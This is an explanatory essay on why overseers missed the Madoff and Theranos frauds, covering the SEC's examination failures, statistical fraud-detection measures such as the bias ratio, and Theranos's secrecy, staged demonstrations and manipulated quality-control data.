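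The consultants then compared holdings. Madoff's confirmations to another client, Fairfield Sentry, listed its position at the end of January 2005. Working backwards through the listed trades, the consultants calculated that Sentry should have held 35,682,300 shares in the 14 companies on 26 January. DTC's records for Madoff's firm showed 90,200, most of which probably belonged to the market-making business. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* gave a comparison in dollars from Kotz's main report.

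| What Madoff's documents showed | Independent record | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1,643,600 Oracle shares traded, 14 March 2005 | about 136,850 | 12 to 1 |
| 35,682,300 shares of 14 companies held, 26 January 2005 | 90,200 | almost 400 to 1 |
| $2.5 billion of large-company shares held, 31 January 2005 | under $18 million | at least 138 to 1 |

Madoff was ready to explain such a discrepancy by saying that he made the trades in Europe before the American markets opened, where American records would not show them. But London opened at 4 a.m. New York time, and the NASD's system accepted trade reports from 8 a.m., so he would have had to trade several hundred thousand shares of each company within about four hours, in a market that professionals considered thin. An examiner could not have disproved his explanation without asking European regulators or banks. The consultants therefore concluded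 that the comparison would have raised a serious warning and that further inquiry would "likely" have exposed the scheme. Kotz was more definite, telling the Senate that following up any of several requests would have exposed it. The consultants' wording is safer, although Madoff would have struggled to find a foreign bank willing to vouch for 35 million shares.

An examiner who asked DTC about shares would have learned much less on days when Fairfield's entire portfolio was supposedly in US Treasury bills. Both American and foreign institutions can hold these bills, so no single record would have settled whether they existed. The consultants could not test the options trades either, because their data were incomplete.

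### Why the examiners stopped short

Both the Washington and New York examiners were looking for front-running, which is illegally trading just ahead of a customer's large order to profit from the price movement it will cause. The suspicion was reasonable in one respect, because Madoff's market-making business saw other people's orders, and misusing them would have explained his steady profits. A separate tip had alleged front-running, and managers in Washington said they focused on it because it was their group's area of expertise.

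Someone who is front-running must be trading, so examiners who ask whether a trade came suspiciously early have already accepted that it took place. On 2 June 2005 a New York examiner concluded that Madoff was not front-running. He noted that Madoff's timing was "excellent (buy low & sell high)" and guessed, without doing any analysis, that Madoff was getting information about orders in Europe. The examiners closed the examination after ruling out front-running, the only explanation they had investigated. Their supervisor later admitted, "we never found [out] why he was making those returns".

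The way the SEC assigned the work made this more likely. The e-mails gave the staff who found them in 2004 "some suspicion as to whether Madoff is trading at all", and Hedgeweek reported that those staff would have followed it up. But the case went to a team that specialised in brokers and had no one experienced in verifying an investment manager's returns or assets. Managers delayed the start to get an examiner who understood options. Madoff then told the team that he had stopped using options after January 2004, and the team dropped the subject. Yet the confirmations it collected from his firm showed trades in stock-index options in January 2005.

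Neither office knew that the other was examining Madoff. The New York team found out in May 2005, when Madoff told them he had already given Washington the information they wanted. Washington had moved its examiners to a project on mutual funds before they finished, and they never resumed the Madoff examination. The papers that Washington sent to New York in June therefore contained no conclusions.

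Examiners also took their doubts to Madoff himself. *Bernard Madoff Interview* (Ostrow and Lamore, 2005) records that the two New York examiners met him on 25 May 2005 to discuss the sceptical articles of 2001. He first told the New York team he had no advisory clients, then four, then "closer to 15", and he became angry when they asked for certain documents. When enforcement lawyers asked a year later how he did so well, he said, "Some people just understand how to analyze the numbers they're looking at" (*Madoff's lies weren't scrutinized*, Los Angeles Times). Kotz found that staff repeatedly caught him in contradictions and then accepted his explanations.

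Some of the reluctance came from fear of doing harm. In June 2005 the New York examiners wanted to visit the feeder funds, but their supervisor refused, apparently in part because he thought the SEC's staff could be sued if the funds then withdrew their money. An examiner can do visible damage by starting a run on an honest firm, but nobody blames him for a question he didn't ask. The harm from false positives is real and explains why they left the funds alone, but it doesn't explain the failure to ask DTC or the NASD for data, which could have been done without clients finding out.

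Kotz found no evidence that financial or other improper connections to Madoff had influenced the staff who worked on the inquiries, or that senior officials had interfered. Eric Swanson, a former assistant director in the examinations office, had a relationship with Madoff's niece and later married her, but Kotz did not find that it had affected the examinations.

Madoff's standing may still have mattered. He had served on SEC advisory committees and industry boards, and Kotz later told Federal News Network that staff "just never believed Bernie Madoff would operate a Ponzi scheme". Both examination teams found that his little-known investment business earned far more than his famous market-making firm, but neither treated this as a reason for concern. The enforcement lawyers were sceptical of Markopolos's complaint almost from the start. They spent most of their effort on whether Madoff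 should register as an investment adviser and whether the funds that used him told their own investors enough. He registered in 2006, but the unit that examined advisers did not inspect him before he confessed.

### "The SEC has already looked at him"

Besides missing the fraud, each inquiry the SEC closed helped Madoff attract more money. When potential investors hesitated, he told them truthfully that the SEC had examined his firm, and Kotz found that this reassured them.

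How much should a clean inquiry reassure an investor? Suppose the investor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a manager is a fraud. Suppose also that an inquiry catches a fraud with probability c and never accuses an honest manager. If the inquiry finds nothing, the chance that the manager is a fraud becomes

0.1 × (1 − c) / (0.1 × (1 − c) + 0.9).

If an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that a fund is a fraud, and an inquiry would catch a fraud 80% of the time, then an inquiry that finds nothing should lower the investor's estimate to about 2%. A second independent inquiry that finds nothing should lower it to about 0.4%. But an inquiry that looks only for front-running has almost no chance of catching a Ponzi scheme, so the estimate should stay at 10% after any number of them. Madoff's clients could see that the SEC had looked, but they had no way of learning what it had looked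 for. They assumed its chance of catching a fraud like his was something like 80%, when it was near zero.

Kotz found that numerous private firms, with no power to demand documents, looked into Madoff's operations and decided that investing with him was unwise. They had noticed the same signs that the SEC considered and dismissed. Staying away protected their own money but didn't warn other investors, who might hear only that the SEC had found no evidence of fraud.

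### What the SEC changed

The inspector general's office followed its findings with 58 recommendations, according to the International Business Times' *Madoff scandal prompts dozens of SEC reforms*. The examinations office accepted all 37 that concerned examinations. The most relevant one requires examiners to check a sample of trades or balances with an independent party whenever an examination involves specific allegations of fraud. Others called for direct access to trading databases, deadlines for assessing tips, and a clear statement from managers that they would support examiners who contacted a firm's clients. The rule on independent checks would have covered the 2004 and 2005 examinations if the staff had treated the complaints as specific allegations of fraud, but it would not help with a fraud that nobody has reported.

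The SEC went some way beyond this. By the summer of 2009 it was training more than 300 examiners to become certified in detecting fraud and had announced an Office of Market Intelligence to sort and track tips. The SEC Historical Society's *The Office of Compliance Inspections and Examinations (OCIE)* records that examiners came to verify custody and assets routinely, which addresses the weakness of waiting for a complaint before checking.

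The agency also changed its rules on custody, or who holds clients' assets. Madoff both managed and held his clients' money, so no outside firm sent them statements. The SEC did not ban this arrangement. American Banker's *SEC Custody Rules Anti-Madoff* reported that the agency introduced surprise annual examinations for advisers who hold client assets, but exempted advisers to investment pools that are audited yearly. That exemption relies on the auditor, and both examination teams had neglected warnings that Madoff's auditor was not independent.

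Congress added a whistleblower programme in the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reform law so that tips like those about Madoff would be taken seriously. In *SEC tip line was meant to stop another Madoff. Is it working?*, Holland described a Bloomberg Law investigation that found the programme often ignored its own rules and kept much of its work from the public. That secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the SEC would now handle a complaint like Markopolos's better.

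## What Madoff's reported returns showed on their own

Unlike the SEC, Markopolos had no power to demand records. He concluded from a short description of Madoff's strategy and a table of monthly returns that the strategy could not have produced those returns. Anyone who received a feeder fund's marketing material could have made the same check.

### A strategy that should follow the market

Madoff's feeder funds called the strategy a "split-strike conversion", and traders know it as a collar. The manager buys shares in a few dozen companies that track the S&P 100, an index of large American companies. He also buys put options, which give him the right to sell the index at a set price, and sells call options, which give the buyer the right to buy it at a higher set price. The puts protect him against a large fall. Selling the calls brings in money to pay for the puts, but he gives up any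 gain above the calls' set price.

Suppose the index stands at 100, the put's price is 95 and the call's is 105. If S is the index at the end of the month, and we leave out what the options cost, the position is then worth

S + max(95 − S, 0) − max(S − 105, 0).

If the index falls to 88, the shares lose 12 and the put pays 7, so the manager loses 5. If it rises to 112, the shares gain 12, but he owes 7 to the holder of the call and keeps 5. Between 95 and 105 neither option pays anything, and the position moves exactly as the index does. The index usually moves by less than 5% in a month, so a collar this wide gains and loses in mostly the same months as the market.

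A manager who wants smoother returns can bring the two prices closer together, but he will earn less. If both are 100, the position is worth 100 whatever the market does. A riskless position can earn only about as much as a Treasury bill, because traders would borrow money to buy one that earned more until the advantage disappeared.

The actuary Susan Forray (2009), in *The Rat Without a Tail*, estimated the cost of the options needed to produce returns as smooth as Madoff's. His reported returns looked like those of a collar with the put about 0.5% below the index and the call 2% to 3% above it. She calculated that those options would have cost about 0.5% of the portfolio every month. The S&P 100 had returned an average of 0.85% a month, so the strategy should have returned about 0.35%, but Madoff reported 0.90%.

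In *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns*, Bernard and Boyle (2009) simulated Madoff's stated strategy on market data from December 1990 to October 2008 and compared the results with the returns of Fairfield Sentry, his feeder fund. Each month the simulation held the S&P 500, which is broader than the index Madoff said he used, bought a put 5% below it and sold a call 5% above it. Volatility in the table is the standard deviation of returns, which measures how widely they scatter around their average. The Sharpe ratio is the return above the risk-free rate divided by volatility. The index's ratio is an approximation from their other figures.

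| December 1990 to October 2008 | Return per year | Volatility | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairfield Sentry, as reported | 10.59% | 2.45% | 2.47 |
| Simulated strategy | 11.68% | 10.72% | 0.66 |
| S&P 500 with dividends | 9.64% | 14.28% | about 0.35 |

The simulated return is slightly higher than Madoff's, but the volatility is more than four times as large. The simulation also overstated the return, because it priced puts and calls as if the market expected the same volatility for both. In practice investors pay extra for insurance against a fall, so puts are relatively expensive. When Bernard and Boyle used realistic prices, the strategy's return dropped by about 5 percentage points a year, to less than 7%.

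They then modeled the strategy using a standard model of share prices. In their main example, its correlation with the index never fell below 0.73, where 1 means two series move together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation for Madoff's reported returns was only 0.3. Using options could not raise the Sharpe ratio above about 0.31, slightly more than the index's own.

Bernard and Boyle concluded that Madoff's claimed returns were "theoretically impossible". This is true of a manager who mechanically holds the index and the two options, but Madoff also claimed to choose his shares well and to move into Treasury bills before the market fell. Bernard and Boyle cite a calculation by Clauss, Roncalli and Weisang that he would have needed to earn an extra 8.5% a year by picking shares, even without using realistic option prices. A manager that skilled would have had little need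 to buy so much protection against losses. This makes his account very hard to believe, but it doesn't mathematically prove the account false. Bernard and Boyle also published after Madoff had confessed, when it was easy to know which fund to examine.

### What Markopolos could show in 2001

Markopolos made similar arguments years earlier, in notes he e-mailed on 1 March 2001, now among the exhibits of the SEC (2001). The date matches the one Kotz gives for the second submission. Markopolos listed 87 months of Madoff's returns beside those of the S&P 500. The index fell in 26 of those months, while Madoff reported losses in three. When the index fell by 14.58% in August 1998, Madoff reported a gain of 0.30%. When it fell by 5.09% in January 2000, he reported a gain of 2.72%.

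The notes compared Madoff's returns with those of two real products. Gateway, a mutual fund with a similar strategy, had earned about 10% a year, compared with Madoff's 15.6%. Markopolos's firm had run a collar that earned about two-thirds of the market's return with a third of its risk. The collar had lost money in months when the market fell, though less than the market did.

Markopolos weakened his case to the SEC by mistakenly overstating Madoff's yearly volatility. He gave it as 4.32%, but the monthly figure in the same table, 0.83%, implies about 2.9% (monthly volatility times the square root of 12), so the reported returns were even smoother than he claimed.

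Markopolos's capacity argument was that Madoff's strategy needed more options than he could have traded unnoticed. On 2 May 2000 the Chicago exchange had 102,745 call contracts on the S&P 100 outstanding. Each covered 100 times the index, which stood at 776.75, so together they covered about $8 billion of shares. The puts covered about $9.5 billion. Madoff's strategy needed calls and puts covering the full value of his shares, which Markopolos put at between $3 billion and $7 billion. Madoff would therefore have sold between 38% and 88% of the calls outstanding on the exchange. Markopolos argued that other traders would have noticed, and traded against, anyone who accounted for even a third of the calls.

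These figures do not quite support the claim in the heading of his notes that not enough options existed. But the fund kept growing, and by 2009 the argument was stronger. Markopolos told Congress that Madoff's claimed positions were several times larger than the whole exchange-traded market, according to *SEC incompetence and secrecy over Madoff enrages Congress*.

Madoff could answer that he bought his options privately from banks, so they would not appear in the exchange's totals. The finance professor Jayanth Varma notes that Markopolos anticipated this answer. Banks limit how much they will risk on a single trading partner, and trades of this size would have broken those limits. Markopolos asked the SEC to confirm the trades directly with the banks' trading staff. An investor could also make a small check himself. An e-mail that Markopolos (2009) forwarded to Kotz contains a third-hand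 story about a fund manager who asked Madoff for his trade tickets, compared them with the public record of option trades, found that none matched, and withdrew his money.

Journalists also questioned the returns. Institutional Investor's *Madoff Tops Charts; Skeptics Ask How* (2001) compared Fairfield Sentry with 41 other hedge funds that had reported from July 1989 to February 2001. Fairfield Sentry had the highest Sharpe ratio, 3.4, and had lost money in only four of 139 months. Two of the others had lower volatility, but they were "market neutral" funds, which normally have low volatility because they try to cancel out the market's movements. Such low volatility was strange for a fund that held shares with a collar.

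More than a dozen traders, money managers and consultants spoke to the reporter anonymously, and most were baffled. Madoff told the reporter, "The strategy is the strategy and the returns are the returns." The sources speculated that he was subsidising his clients with profits from market-making, and the article does not mention a Ponzi scheme.

Markopolos's notes gave the SEC three possible explanations: Madoff was extraordinarily talented or lucky, the returns were real but came from something other than the advertised strategy, or the fund was a Ponzi scheme. The smooth returns and missing options are strong evidence against the first. They don't distinguish between the other two, because front-running could also produce steady profits that had little to do with the market. The e-mails of Lamore, Nee and Markopolos (2005) show that in November 2005 Markopolos still allowed a slight chance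 that the returns came from front-running. Meanwhile, an SEC examiner dismissed his analysis, believing that Markopolos did not understand Madoff's business.

### Counting small losses: the bias ratio

An investor can also look for invented returns without knowing anything about the strategy. Monthly returns normally spread around an average with no break at zero, so a fund with many small gains should also have a fair number of small losses. A manager who reports small losses as small gains leaves a gap just below zero in the distribution of reported returns.

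Adil Abdulali, a risk manager at the investment firm Protégé Partners, invented the bias ratio to measure this gap. If r is a month's return and σ is the standard deviation of the fund's monthly returns, then

bias ratio = (number of months with 0 ≤ r ≤ σ) / (1 + number of months with −σ ≤ r < 0).

Adding one to the denominator avoids dividing by zero when a fund has no small losses. The table lists ten hypothetical monthly returns, in percent, and the version a dishonest manager reports.

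| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True return | 3.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reported return | 3.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The true returns have a standard deviation of about 1.4%. Four of them lie between 0 and 1.4%, and three lie between −1.4% and 0, so the bias ratio is 4 / (1 + 3) = 1. The manager reports the three small losses as small gains and changes nothing else. The standard deviation falls to about 1.2%, and the reported series has seven small gains and no small losses, so the bias ratio rises to 7 / (1 + 0) = 7. The average return rises only from 0.40% to 0.64%, and the fund still reports its worst month, so an investor who glanced at the record would probably see nothing odd.

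The same formula can be applied to the 87 monthly returns in Markopolos's notes. Their standard deviation is 0.83%. Of these returns, 24 lie between 0 and 0.83% and two lie between −0.83% and 0, so the bias ratio is 24 / (1 + 2) = 8.

However, much of that 8 comes from the high average. An honest fund with Madoff's average (1.24% a month) and volatility, and with returns that followed a bell curve, would have about 21 small gains and five small losses in 87 months, for a ratio of about 3.4. It would have two small losses or fewer about one time in ten. On this record, then, the missing losses add only modest evidence to what the Sharpe ratio already gives. It is more remarkable that a fund holding shares could have such a high average and such low volatility for seven years.

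Douady, Abdulali and Adlerberg (2009), in *The Madoff Case*, report a much better result for the bias ratio. They calculated it for 2,281 hedge funds that mainly traded shares and marked 20 as suspicious, six of which had invested with Madoff. Using the Sharpe ratio on 1,952 funds, they marked 78, of which also six had invested with Madoff. Madoff funds therefore made up 30% of those marked using the bias ratio and about 8% of those marked using the Sharpe ratio.

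Several facts weaken this comparison. Abdulali invented the bias ratio, Ingmar Adlerberg was the chief executive of Riskdata, and Riskdata sells software that calculates the ratio. They published in February 2009, two months after Madoff's confession, so they already knew which funds they needed to catch. Their histograms put the ratio's cut-off at about 6, and Fairfield Sentry had scored between 6 and 7 since 2005. The two tests also covered different sets of funds. The six Madoff funds all reported nearly the same returns from the same source, so catching them counts as finding one fraud.

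Douady and colleagues also give the ratios of two earlier frauds, Bayou (6) and Beacon Hill (7), which suggests that the ratio detects frauds other than Madoff's. But they do not say how many known frauds had low ratios, so it is unclear how many the test would miss. It is also unknown whether the other 14 marked funds were frauds.

### How many flagged funds are honest

Bollen and Pool (2012), in *Suspicious Patterns in Hedge Fund Returns and the Risk of Fraud*, ran a fairer test. They defined a set of performance flags and checked whether funds that the SEC or investors had accused of wrongdoing triggered them more often than other funds. The flags, listed in Bilney's (2013) summary of the same title, include too few losses, returns that repeat too often, an odd distribution of the last digit, and returns unrelated to any common investment style. For example, a fund triggers the first flag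 if its number of losses had less than a 10% probability.

An earlier version of the study covered 8,770 funds, of which 195 had faced SEC action or an investor lawsuit, according to Luce (2019), in *Study Supports SEC Approach to Detecting Hedge Fund Fraud*. Returns unrelated to any common style triggered a flag for 51% of the funds accused of misreporting and 23% of the unaccused funds. In the published study, Bollen and Pool combined the flags into one risk score. Almost 50% of the misreporting funds scored above a level that only 10% of the unaccused funds exceeded.

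Accused funds are rare, so nearly all the flagged funds are ones that nobody had accused, even though these rates make the flags look quite good. The count of 195 is itself an upper limit on the number of misreporting funds, because some of the 195 had broken trading rules but had not misreported their returns.

| | Returns unrelated to any common style | High combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged misreporting funds | 51% of 195 ≈ 99 | 50% of 195 ≈ 98 |
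| Flagged unaccused funds | 23% of 8,575 ≈ 1,972 | 10% of 8,575 ≈ 858 |
| Unaccused share of all flagged funds | 95% | 90% |

With fewer than 195 misreporting funds, the shares in the last row would be higher still.

Some frauds are never caught, so not every unaccused fund is honest. Suppose that 5% of the 8,575 unaccused funds, about 430, were misreporting, and that half of these had high scores, as among the accused. Then about 310 of the 956 high-scoring funds, including the accused ones, would be misreporting, which is roughly a third. That would make the score much more useful, but nobody knows whether the true figure is 1%, 5% or 10%. On the other hand, the SEC may have investigated some of the accused funds partly because their returns looked odd, which would make the flags look better at finding fraud than they are.

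Whether a 90% error rate among flagged funds matters depends on what the overseer does next. Publicly accusing 956 funds on this evidence would do great harm, since most may be innocent. Quietly comparing a fund's claimed holdings with a custodian's records would do far less harm. The score would let an examiner find about half of the misreporting funds by checking about a tenth of all funds. Bollen compared a similar approach to how the US tax authority selects returns to audit.

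### A deceiver who knows the test

These tests work best when the person inventing the returns does not know which tests an overseer will run. Some fund managers seem to adjust to being checked. Bollen and Pool (2009), in *Do Hedge Fund Managers Misreport Returns?*, pooled the monthly returns of many hedge funds and found far more small gains than small losses, the pattern the bias ratio measures. The pattern disappeared in the three months before an audit. If the managers had produced it by skilfully avoiding losses, an approaching audit should have made no difference.

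Madoff could have avoided a suspicious bias ratio with very small changes to his reported returns. The five smallest gains in the 87 months add up to 0.62 percentage points. If he had reported them as losses of the same size, his bias ratio would have fallen from 8 to about 2.5, within the range of 1 to 3 where Douady and colleagues found most funds. His clients' reported returns would have been about 1.2 points lower in total over more than seven years.

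A test based on the Sharpe ratio is harder to pass, but adding random noise would be enough. If Madoff had added noise with a standard deviation of 2% a month, his yearly volatility would have risen to about 7.5%, and he would have reported losses in about 25 of the 87 months, almost as many as the index. Inventing noise takes some care. The physicist Jan Hendrik Schön was caught partly because he used the same noise in graphs of different experiments.

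But random noise would not have made Madoff's returns follow the market. His losses would have come at the wrong times, and the correlation with the index would have been even lower. To follow the market, he would have had to report losses when it fell, including about 5% in August 1998 if his put was 5% below the index. Bernard and Boyle observed that his returns appealed to even the most cautious investors. The London fund manager in Markopolos's notes put more than $200 million with Madoff because the returns had low volatility, although Madoff had refused to let outside accountants in. But losses of 5% in a month might have driven such investors away, and a Ponzi scheme depends on their staying.

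Bilney also warns that dishonest managers may change their methods once they know about the flags, but he expects the flags to remain useful because they reflect what managers want to report. The later case of AIJ Investment Advisors supports him. The Japanese firm, which claimed a return of 241% since 2002, kept reporting smooth returns after Madoff's fall. An industry newsletter called the returns "unnaturally stable" in 2009, according to Vanderbilt University's *Do not ignore signs of hedge fund fraud* (2012), but the scandal did not break until 2012.

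A more patient deceiver could have passed all of these tests by calculating each month what a real collar would have earned, as Bernard and Boyle did, then adding a fraction of a percent for skill and reporting the result. His returns would have followed the market and included ordinary losses, and an honest fund could have produced the same numbers. The record would have been less attractive to investors, but no statistical test of it could have shown that he had never bought the shares.

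## Theranos: trade secrecy in place of inspection

Anyone with some volunteers and a modest budget could check Theranos's blood tests by sending each person's blood to both Theranos and an ordinary laboratory and comparing the results. By contrast, only a few institutions could see Madoff's holdings. Theranos began selling tests to the public in autumn 2013, but the first independent comparison did not appear until March 2016. In the meantime, the company responded to technical questions by saying that its methods were trade secrets.

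### What the company claimed and what its device did

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and ran it until 2018. Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, her romantic partner, joined in 2009 and became its president. Theranos claimed that it could run fast, accurate and cheap blood tests on a drop from a fingertip, whereas laboratories normally draw tubes of blood from a vein in the arm. At its height, investors valued the company at $9 billion.

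Much of what follows comes from the opinion in the Ninth Circuit's *Appendix* (2026), in which the federal appeals court upheld both executives' fraud convictions. Theranos developed 300 tests for small samples but ran only twelve of them on the Edison, the one device of its own that it used on patients. It ran the others on machines bought from other manufacturers, sometimes after modifying them.

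The modifications also caused problems. Commercial machines need more blood than a fingertip gives, so Theranos diluted some samples to increase their volume. A laboratory must multiply the reading from a diluted sample to correct for the dilution, which also multiplies any error in the reading. If a patient's potassium is 4.6 units and the laboratory dilutes the sample fivefold, the machine should read 0.92. If it reads 0.1 too high, the laboratory reports 5.1, which many doctors would consider abnormal. Squeezing blood from a finger also tends to burst red blood cells, and their contents can distort a result. Adam Rosendorff, a former director of the Theranos laboratory, testified that this happened more often with its fingertip samples than with blood from a vein.

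### Demonstrations, logos and famous directors

Theranos invited investors and other important guests to demonstrations of its technology. They gave blood in a room with an Edison or a newer prototype, which appeared to analyse it. The device was actually running a "null protocol" that tested nothing, while employees secretly ran some of the samples on proven commercial machines. The results from those machines were probably about right, so a guest who compared them with a recent test from his own doctor would have found little to worry about.

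Holmes also sent Walgreens, the pharmacy chain that offered Theranos tests in its stores, reports that praised the device and carried the logos of Pfizer, GlaxoSmithKline and Schering-Plough. She described them as the drug companies' independent technical validation. She later admitted that she had added the logos herself, and representatives of the drug companies testified that the companies had not validated the technology or approved the use of their logos. Pfizer had examined Theranos in 2008. Its representative found the answers to his technical questions evasive, and the two companies had no meaningful dealings after that. Investors who saw the Pfizer logo years later took it as an endorsement.

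Some of the false claims had nothing to do with chemistry, so trade secrecy would not have stopped investors from checking them with the Pentagon or asking for a tax return. Theranos had no revenue in 2012 or 2013, but one investor testified that Holmes and Balwani had told him it had earned $200 million from the Department of Defense. Another received documents projecting a $230 million profit by the end of 2015, a year for which Theranos reported total income of under $2 million to the IRS. Several believed that the armed forces were using the Edison in the field, but the military never used it there.

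The board also reassured people. By 2013 it included the former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, the former defense secretary William Perry, and General James Mattis. Two directors had medical backgrounds, the surgeon and former senator Bill Frist and the epidemiologist William Foege, but neither had made a career of running clinical laboratories. Holmes held almost all the voting power, so the directors could not outvote her. Enron's directors had at least understood accounting. The Theranos directors could judge whether the army might want a portable blood analyser, but they had to rely on others to tell them whether it worked.

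### Investors who asked for evidence

Google Ventures, the investment arm of Google's parent company, considered Theranos and declined. Its chief executive at the time, Bill Maris, told Business Insider in 2015 that his team could not make sense of the company's explanations, so it sent an employee to Walgreens to buy a test. Staff there wanted to draw blood from the employee's arm. This didn't prove fraud, since a new company might reasonably use ordinary methods for some tests, but it contradicted Theranos's main selling point and was easy to discover. Walgreens itself cut back the number of stores offering the service, partly because a high share of customers had blood drawn from a vein, while Holmes and Balwani were telling investors that the partnership was growing.

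Lisa Peterson, who handled an investment of about $100 million for the DeVos family, testified that her team avoided checking too much because it feared that Holmes would withdraw the invitation to invest. That fear makes sense for each investor individually, since demanding data may mean losing a place in a very profitable deal, and trusting the other backers saves time. Investors also gave weight to the support that Pfizer, Walgreens and the army appeared to give the technology. But they had learned of it mostly from Holmes and Balwani, so these seemingly separate endorsements all depended on the same two people.

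### A test that no outsider had to approve

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before companies sell them in the United States, but for decades it chose not to enforce this requirement for tests that a laboratory designs and uses itself. The exemption made sense for hospital laboratories that adapted a test for their own patients. Theranos qualified for it by keeping its devices in its own laboratories and having Walgreens stores send blood there. It could then sell results from the Edison across whole cities without first showing the FDA that the device worked. The FDA did review and clear one Theranos test, for a herpes virus, in July 2015.

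In 2024 the FDA issued a rule to end the exemption in stages. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025, before the first stage took effect.

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees medical laboratories, checked that each laboratory had qualified staff and sound procedures, but left the laboratory to establish the accuracy of its own tests. CMS required one outside check, called proficiency testing. An approved organisation sends a laboratory samples whose contents the laboratory doesn't know, then grades the results the laboratory reports. The laboratory must handle these samples as it handles patients' samples, because otherwise the grade would be little evidence of how accurate patients' results are.

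Theranos ran the proficiency samples on commercial machines and patients' samples on its own devices. Mark Pandori, another former laboratory director, testified that when the laboratory ran the same tests on both, the differences made him question the accuracy of the Theranos device. The outside organisation controlled the samples and knew the right answers, which is more than the SEC's examiners arranged with Madoff. But Theranos chose the machine, so the organisation graded the commercial machines, which nobody doubted, instead of Theranos's own devices.

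### Secrecy as a reason not to look

Much of what is known about Theranos's secrecy comes from John Carreyrou, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who exposed the company, and his book *Bad Blood* (2018). Walgreens hired a laboratory consultant, Kevin Hunter, to assess Theranos, but when he visited in 2010, Holmes would not let him see the laboratory. She also declined his proposal to test about 50 patients at both Theranos and Stanford's hospital. Hunter told Walgreens that he was suspicious, but its executives worried that their rival CVS would take the deal if they hesitated. Walgreens also had a favourable opinion from scientists at Johns Hopkins University, who had looked at data that Theranos brought them but had not tried the device in their own laboratory.

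Regulators had a legal right to enter, so Theranos could not refuse them. When a state inspector visited the California laboratory in late 2013, Balwani told employees not to go in or out of the room that held the Edisons. The inspector toured the part of the laboratory with the commercial machines, found minor problems and left. She had no reason to ask to see another room because she did not know the company was using a new kind of device.

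Employees and visitors signed non-disclosure agreements, which the company's lawyers enforced aggressively. The lawyers threatened to sue two former employees, Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, over confidential information, and also threatened the *Journal* before it published. Tyler's grandfather, George Shultz, sided with Holmes against him for a long time, and Tyler's parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal defence. Employees who wanted to report failing tests therefore had to be willing and able to pay for a legal fight over whether the results were trade secrets.

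The Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis criticized Theranos in the medical journal *JAMA* in February 2015, eight months before the scandal broke. He pointed out that the company had become famous through newspapers and magazines while publishing almost nothing in peer-reviewed journals. He called this "stealth research" but did not accuse the company of fraud. Without published methods and data, other scientists could not tell whether Theranos had made a breakthrough or a mistake.

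A lack of published research is a poor test for fraud on its own, however. Ioannidis and two colleagues later looked at health start-ups worth more than $1 billion and found that many had published very little. Most of them are presumably honest. An investor who refused to fund any company without peer-reviewed papers would have avoided Theranos, but also a large part of the industry.

### Inspecting a secret method

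A small company with a new device has good reasons for secrecy. A competitor might copy the design and manufacture it sooner. A patent protects an invention for a limited time but requires the owner to publish how it works. Some knowledge, such as how to coat a cartridge, is hard to patent or to defend in court. American law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that shows visitors everything can lose that protection. Early results are also often bad, and a rival could quote them out of context.

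These reasons are much stronger for an unfinished device than for one whose results doctors are using to treat people. They also justify hiding how a device works, but not how accurate it is, and overseers can learn its accuracy without learning how it works.

The simplest method is a blind split-sample test. An overseer divides one blood sample in two and sends one half to the new laboratory and the other to an established one, under invented patient names and through the usual channels. Neither laboratory knows which samples belong to the test, so neither can give them special treatment. For each sample, the overseer calculates the percentage difference

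d = 100 × (new result − established result) / established result.

The average of d shows whether the new laboratory reads consistently high or low. With n samples, the uncertainty in that average (its standard error) is s / √n, where s is the standard deviation of d. Suppose a new laboratory reads 9% low on cholesterol, close to the gap that researchers later measured at Theranos, and s is 8%. With 40 people, the standard error is 8 / √40, or about 1.3%, so the gap is about seven times the standard error. With ten people, the standard error would be about 2.5%, and the gap would still be clear. Hunter's 50 patients would have been more than enough to detect a fault of this size, though detecting rare errors, such as a false positive on an HIV test, takes far more samples.

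A drop of blood from a finger is too small to split between two laboratories, so an overseer checking a company like Theranos would have to take finger and vein blood from the same person within a few minutes. The two kinds of blood differ slightly, which could explain some of the disagreement between the results. Sending some people back for a second finger test under another name would show how much the company's own results vary, and the difference between finger and vein blood could not explain that variation.

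Theranos would have passed this test if it had drawn every sample from a vein and run it on a good commercial machine, but its claim to investors about its own technology would still have been false. To check that claim, an inspector needs control of the device. The inspector could borrow a sealed Edison, load coded samples in a room with no company staff and no network connection, and read the results from the machine. A device running a null protocol would produce no results. The company would have to reveal only which tests the device could run and how accurately.

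Overseers can inspect secret technology under a promise of confidentiality. The FDA routinely reviews manufacturers' secret designs, and a federal official who leaks a trade secret commits a crime. Investors and retailers can hire a laboratory specialist on similar terms. Holmes could have agreed to any of these arrangements without losing legal protection for her trade secrets, which makes her refusal of a simple comparison more suspicious than her refusal to explain the chemistry.

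### How the device's failures came out

Cheung joined the laboratory straight from university in October 2013. Before testing patients, she ran control samples, which contain a known amount of the substance being measured. *Startup Ethics*, a scholarly study of the conduct of Theranos scientists and engineers, describes one order for a vitamin D test. A control failed if its result was more than two standard deviations from the known value. An accurate machine whose errors follow a bell curve fails this check about 5% of the time, and fails two in a row about once in 500 attempts. The Edison failed twice, and an employee from research and development then deleted two data points as outliers, tested the patient's sample and sent out the result.

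Deleting readings can make an inaccurate device pass a quality-control test. Suppose the control contains 30 units, results from 26 to 34 pass, and the device takes six readings of 29, 30, 31, 32, 41 and 47. The average is 35, so it fails. Without the two highest readings the average is 30.5, and it passes. Laboratories may discard readings under a rule they set beforehand, but Cheung testified that Theranos had no definition of an outlier and nobody in charge of deciding. The person deleting the readings also knew the right answer for the control, which nobody knows for a patient's blood, so the same method can't show which of a patient's readings to delete.

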